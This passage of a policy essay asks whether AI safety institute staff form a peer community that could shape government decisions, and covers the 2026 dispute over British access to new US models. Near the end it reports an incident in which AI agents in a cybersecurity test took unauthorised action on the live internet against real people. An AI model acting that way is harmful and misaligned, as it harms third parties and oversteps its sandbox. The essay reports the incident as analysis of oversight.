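Of the 46 people in the first list, 33 appear in the second. This continuity is greatest in Korea, Kenya and France. The UK, which now coordinates the network, named entirely different people, possibly because it assigned another team. The two exercises were only about five months apart, so the figures do not show whether the same people will still be dealing with one another in five years. Some contributors may also have worked only with colleagues from their own country.

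By October 2026 the network had published no further joint exercise. Working on the guidance will have kept some members in contact, but probably fewer than a test that needs annotators in nine languages would.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has attracted excellent technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. People who accept lower pay to test models for the public presumably care about the work, which could strengthen a peer community. They can also leave for better-paid jobs, which could weaken the community because staff who join AI companies will no longer attend meetings with their foreign colleagues.

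The effect on conduct is harder to predict. Adolph argued that central bankers try to please those who may hire them next. A tester who hopes to work for an AI company may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result about its model, or may want to impress the company by finding a flaw that its own staff missed. Contributor lists do not include people's earlier or later employers, so settling this would require personnel records, ideally for the same people over several years.

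### Private conversations and staff exchanges

The institutes talk frankly about methods and even publish their errors, but they have more reason to be guarded about new models. In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test a model if it would share the results with nine other institutes. They also expected governments to share findings about national security, such as how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, only with countries they already exchange intelligence with.

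On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that they had first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the network's ten members do not belong to the alliance. Officials have most reason to be candid when they discuss what the newest models can do, and those discussions may therefore take place in a smaller group. A British tester may come to care more about the opinions of a few Canadians and Americans than about those of colleagues in Nairobi or Paris.

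The same agreement commits the two governments to exchange information regularly on model capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, though the announcement gives no numbers or dates. A Canadian who spent a year at the British institute would see her colleagues there on more than 200 working days, compared with a few days a year at the network's meetings. She would also learn how they behave when a test goes wrong or a deadline is close, which is difficult to judge from a report.

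### Whose respect do the testers want?

The institutes' staff have reason to care about the opinions of machine learning researchers and the companies whose models they test, as well as those of foreign officials. Officials value a reliable partner, researchers value new and careful results, and companies would probably like testers who are competent and discreet.

Several signs suggest that researchers matter a great deal. The members held their San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS and their Seoul meeting alongside ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Of the 27 works listed at the end of the best practice document, 15 are research papers and only nine come from governments. British institute staff wrote or co-wrote several of those papers, and one is joint work by the British and American institutes. These signs are not conclusive, because it is cheaper to meet where many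 of the staff are already going, and most knowledge about testing AI is in research papers.

Industry representatives also attended both meetings. The UK institute relies on companies' goodwill to see models before release, so its staff cannot ignore what they think. Other governments' institutes depend on British work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several of them use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Staff who maintain a tool that foreign colleagues use every day will hear quickly when something breaks.

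A French or Korean tester is both a foreign official and a machine learning researcher, so the two audiences overlap. Institute staff, unlike the early Basel supervisors, may therefore be joining an existing profession. That gives them shared standards from the start, and researchers would still respect them if the network stopped meeting. But most members of that profession do not work for governments. Testers who mainly want researchers to admire them will take care to use sound methods, but they will not necessarily press their own governments to act on the results.

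### A young profession or a working group

Optimists about the network can point to the early Basel Committee, which agreed on how to count a bank's foreign subsidiaries before it adopted common capital rules. The AI institutes have gone from mismatched scores to written guidance in less than two years. Members of a new profession agree on shared measurements early because they cannot judge one another's conduct until they agree on how to describe it.

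A sceptic would reply that the testers may have agreed from the start. Most machine learning researchers would accept that a test needs a clear purpose and should be repeatable, and people who choose to test AI for a government probably feel this more strongly than most. The eight points of consensus could therefore be largely a selection effect. The network has also met only a handful of times, and it has narrowed its subject from AI safety to measurement. In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo recommended that it work towards agreement on safety frameworks, the companies' published plans for limiting severe risks. That would have given members views on how companies should behave, but the guidance they wrote is about how to run a test.

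Both views fit the documents, partly because they apply to different people. Decent evidence suggests that the few dozen testers who worked together on two exercises share techniques and standards. There is much less evidence of this for the heads of the institutes or for ministry officials, who would have to care about their foreign counterparts before peer influence could reach a government's decisions. The network plans to write guidance on testing agents next, which will be harder to agree on because its members have already disagreed about what counts as safe behaviour by an agent.

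All this evidence concerns the conditions for a peer community, not its effects. Jongen learned that anti-bribery delegates felt pressure from their group by asking them. The AI network's reports and Adan and colleagues' coding include no such question, so they cannot show whether a tester has ever changed a result, method or recommendation to keep a foreign colleague's respect.

A British–Canadian staff exchange would give researchers a chance to find out. They could run a study close to the ideal one Beyers described, comparing staff who take part with colleagues who applied but stayed at home. The sample would be small, but the exchange has not begun, so there is still time to ask the first round of questions.

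## Could AI officials' standing among peers change what governments do?

A tester's wish for her foreign colleagues' respect can affect only the decisions that she or her institute makes. She can usually decide how to run a test and describe the result, but in most countries she cannot require a company to show her a new model or to hold back one she thinks is dangerous.

### What the institutes can decide

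The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release and informs British and allied policymakers. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would require legislation. If its testers find a serious danger, they can warn the company, tell ministers or publish their findings, but they cannot stop the release.

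NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the tasks of the American institute, which used to be called CAISI. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad, where it is supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute had already promised, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), to keep advocating US interests in the network of AI institutes. An American official who backed a stricter rule at a network meeting to please her foreign peers could therefore be acting against a written instruction.

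CAISSI's staff also seem to be losing some of their independence. Two former officials said that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre had no permanent head, as one director lost the job within days of starting in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the story, the centre had also stopped publishing its research. That now looks partly out of date, because NIST lists a new CAISSI draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, open for comment until February 2027.

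The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers behind it. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine, and its political leaders may be worried about trade with the United States, but an AI Office official can choose which questions to ask and draft the decision.

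Singapore's institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has no comparable powers, and the country has mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI. The institute has influence in the network because it does so much of the testing and Singapore's government is willing to organise meetings that others attend.

The table places the four bodies on the scale of delegated discretion, from decisions they do not make to decisions they make almost alone. The placements are rough judgements based on formal powers, which the American experience with Basel II showed to be an imperfect guide.

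| Body | How to test and what to publish | Whether it sees a new model | Whether a company must change or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Low | None |
| CAISSI, United States | Medium, perhaps falling | Low | None |
| EU AI Office | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Singapore's institute | High | Low | None |

Officials' concern for their standing among peers is most likely to affect binding decisions about AI at the EU AI Office, if it affects them anywhere. But the Office has played only a small part in the network's joint tests, and the institutes whose staff know one another best have little say over what companies do.

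Testers without formal powers can still influence ministers by telling them something they didn't know, as Haas's experts do. In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said afterwards that many other countries were keen to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If a tester reports an unwelcome result more candidly because foreign colleagues expect it of her, ministers in several countries may act on it. But this only works while companies let her test their models.

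### The dispute over new American models

In September 2026 British testers lost some of that access. The White House had for several months been taking more control over who saw new models.

- In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. By mid-July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
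- In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. It had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.
- On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called it the institute's second blow in a month.
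- On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports. Five days later the new body said that developers had to report security incidents involving their models.
- On 11 October the Telegraph newspaper reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary, which gave no reason for the reversal.

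Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But British testers had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days when the Telegraph published its report. If they had not seen the other three models before 22 September, the reversal came too late for them to test those before release.

A senior official told Politico that the White House made its request to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners, an explanation that Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and other outlets repeated. This is a plausible worry about models that are good at finding security holes. The official also gave a simpler explanation, "Because they're American companies", and said that the government followed this policy with every new frontier model (Stan,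 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Anthropic had not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Five weeks before the first reports about the model, the institute had disclosed that AI models had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic was retaliating or had lost confidence in the institute, but the article notes that the company had not linked its decision to those findings.

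The reasons for the reversal are less clear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, which suggests ordinary diplomacy between governments. But the administration may have changed its mind about British testing for its own reasons. It was also becoming stricter with AI companies that week, and its own testing centre is much smaller than Britain's.

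None of these accounts mentions the testers on either side. They certainly knew one another, because in July, two months before the dispute, the two institutes had published a joint evaluation of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These ties did not prevent the White House's request. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is not a member of the network, so the officials responsible may never have met the British testers.

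American testers may have argued for their British colleagues in private and may have helped to change the decision. Narayan may have used arguments that British testers had learned from American ones. The public evidence doesn't show whether any of this happened. But reports of the dispute mention no public protest from the other institutes, whereas the heads of several central banks declared their solidarity with Powell within two days when American prosecutors threatened him in January. An AI institute would take a bigger risk by protesting publicly, because it needs American companies' models to do its job.

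### Ministry officials

Officials in technology and foreign ministries are closer than testers to government decisions, since they draft laws, advise ministers and negotiate the statements that governments sign at summits. But they seem less likely to form a peer community.

The AI summits are a poor setting for a peer community. Britain held the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. Each host chose its own theme and guest list, and there is no permanent membership. The ministers in charge also change quickly. Britain had three technology secretaries between the first summit and the one in India in February 2026. The civil servants who prepare the meetings may stay longer, but their turnover is hard to measure because summit statements list countries, not the people who negotiated the text.

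Instructions also bind ministry officials more tightly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which about sixty countries supported. British officials had started the summits only 15 months earlier, so they had as much reason as anyone to care what their foreign colleagues would think. Britain's government had changed since then. It said the statement was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security, so the officials may have agreed with the refusal.

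Ministry officials find it hard to judge one another because they lack a shared technique. A tester can find a fault in a colleague's score by reading her code, but officials have no similar way to check a counterpart's claim that her government takes AI risks seriously. Some are lawyers, others are career diplomats or engineers, and they may not agree on what a good AI policy looks like. The OECD's anti-bribery delegates have detailed country reviews to help them judge one another, but ministry officials who work on AI have nothing as demanding.

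Smaller, more regular meetings are more promising. The G7 has only seven countries, and its officials negotiated a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD has a standing working party on AI governance. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which the think tanks Brookings and CEPS set up in 2020, holds regular dialogues for outside experts and officials from seven governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was a briefing for participants in its dialogue of 23 July. An official who attends such meetings for several years could easily come to care what the others think of her, though her minister is less likely to care.

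Britain's plans for the G20 would be a useful test. According to Butcher, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Officials would meet repeatedly over a year to prepare a text. But the presidency passes to another country at the end of that year, and the next host may have other priorities.

### China and the other missing members

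Chinese companies make some of the most capable models outside the United States, but China does not belong to the AI institutes' network and has begun to build its own institutions. In early 2025, several Chinese research bodies presented a joint association as their country's counterpart to the AI institutes. That July, the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. Officials from developing countries may therefore end up with two groups of foreign colleagues to impress, as Kyrgyz central bankers already have.

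Direct talks between the American and Chinese governments have been too rare to create personal ties. The two sides held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By the time of their September 2026 dialogue, the United States had a different president, so few American officials are likely to have attended both. By comparison, China's test-ban negotiators met their counterparts almost every day.

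Scientific meetings do better. Singapore held an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and another in May 2026. The second produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Four of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese universities or laboratories. Two contributors come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Others work for the British, Korean and Japanese institutes, the EU AI Office and Singapore's government. No contributor is listed with an American agency, though a few are listed without any affiliation.

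China's government researchers meet some of the network's members there, while the Americans seem to be missing. Several of the scientists who organised the first exchange also organised the second, which is a start. But the participants meet for only a few days a year, and most of them are academics, company staff or campaigners. Even an official who attended both meetings would have spent less time with her Chinese counterparts than a Basel supervisor spends with foreign counterparts in a year.

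The scientists did agree on a good deal. They called for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for secure access for independent testers. Bengio and colleagues stress that the text is not a policy document. It could affect policy through persuasion if researchers take an idea home and convince their own officials, the way Richard Garwin's arguments seem to have influenced one Chinese weapons institute.

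India is missing from the network too, though someone from its technology ministry contributed to the Singapore document. Germany is not a separate member, but the European Union represents it indirectly. These absences matter less than China's, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

### Could respect help governments keep AI pledges?

Governments have made many pledges about AI that nobody can enforce. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would develop proposals for common thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the next summit. They adopted no such thresholds in Paris nine months later. No court or regulator could ask them why, and several of the governments had changed. Officials who expected to keep meeting one another would have been the natural people to raise the subject. A peer community could be useful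 because these pledges have little else to support them.

Some features of AI testing would help peers influence governments. A colleague can rerun a test within weeks, whereas it may take years to find out whether a banking supervisor enforces her rules. Many governments are also still deciding what to do about AI, so officials have fewer old commitments to defend than trade ministries do, for example. If members of the network expected one another to publish their testing failures, each new head of an institute would face the same expectation. The EU could also give some peer norms legal force, for instance if its AI Office required tests that colleagues abroad regarded as good practice.

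The main objection is that AI officials do not make the important decisions. The White House could cut off British testers without asking either institute. CAISSI is also tasked with resisting foreign regulation, so its staff have instructions to oppose some of the norms that would earn them respect abroad. And because American law has no general requirement that companies submit their models, CAISSI could do little more than advise, even if its staff fully agreed with their foreign colleagues.

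Governments also have a lot at stake. China resisted years of foreign disapproval and accepted a ban on nuclear tests only when it had nearly finished its own series. A government that thinks an AI model gives it a military or economic lead may be just as unwilling to delay it, and companies will lobby hard against delays that cost them money. Officials may then sign general statements but not carry out the expensive parts, as happened in some countries with Basel II.

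Better agreement among testers may not address the main problem either. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies also need stronger incentives and more accountability. Testers who respect one another can improve their methods without changing any company's incentives. Their closeness could also make things worse. All the institutes except perhaps the EU's need companies' goodwill, so testers might quietly agree not to publish results that embarrass a developer. And if every institute copied the same flawed test, the network would be less likely to notice a dangerous model than ten institutes working separately.

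These objections are strongest against pledges to delay a model or give up a capability. Less demanding promises have a better chance, such as promises to publish test methods, rerun a colleague's test or report an incident within a fixed time. Officials can keep many of these without asking a minister, and their colleagues can see whether they do.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from cases in which an official did what foreign colleagues expected even though it was inconvenient at home. Researchers would also have to rule out pressure from other sources, especially companies, journalists and ministers.

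- **An institute changes a method that suited its own government.** Singapore's corrected maths score does not qualify, because the old score had no political value and the other teams had found a real fault. It would be more informative if colleagues criticised a test that made a national company's model look safe, and the institute replaced it before any outside critic had noticed.
- **An institute discloses a failure that it could have hidden.** The network's members would have to have asked for such disclosures beforehand, or criticised the institute for keeping quiet.
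- **CAISSI publishes an unwelcome comparison with China.** Its tasks include assessing foreign models and the state of international competition. The joint British–American test found that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models, as the AI Security Institute reports, which officials in Washington were probably glad to hear. A finding that a Chinese model was ahead, with the full methods and margins of error that the network recommends, would be harder for them to publish.
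- **The EU AI Office is as strict with a European developer as with American ones.** This would be evidence of peer influence if foreign colleagues had complained of favouritism and European governments wanted leniency.
- **An official asks for different instructions because of a promise to counterparts.** Sha Zukang says he did this in 1995. Emails and internal memoranda would show it better than interviews, but governments release them slowly. British files on the dispute of 2026 would normally reach the National Archives after 20 years.
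- **Institutes whose staff have worked together recover faster from a political dispute.** Researchers could compare how soon pairs of institutes resume joint tests after their governments quarrel. They would need to allow for alliances, since close allies both cooperate more and make up sooner.

An incident at Britain's own AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to apply even a simple test. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later and also changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

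The disclosure was embarrassing for a body whose job is to make AI safer, and it came within days. But some of the people affected might have gone public anyway, and the companies whose models were involved also had to know. Nothing in the institute's announcement suggests that foreign colleagues had asked for it. CAISSI has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, which may have been a response to either the British report or incidents at AI companies. Clearer evidence of peer influence would be another institute publishing a similar failure, one that no outsider could have detected, because the British had published theirs.
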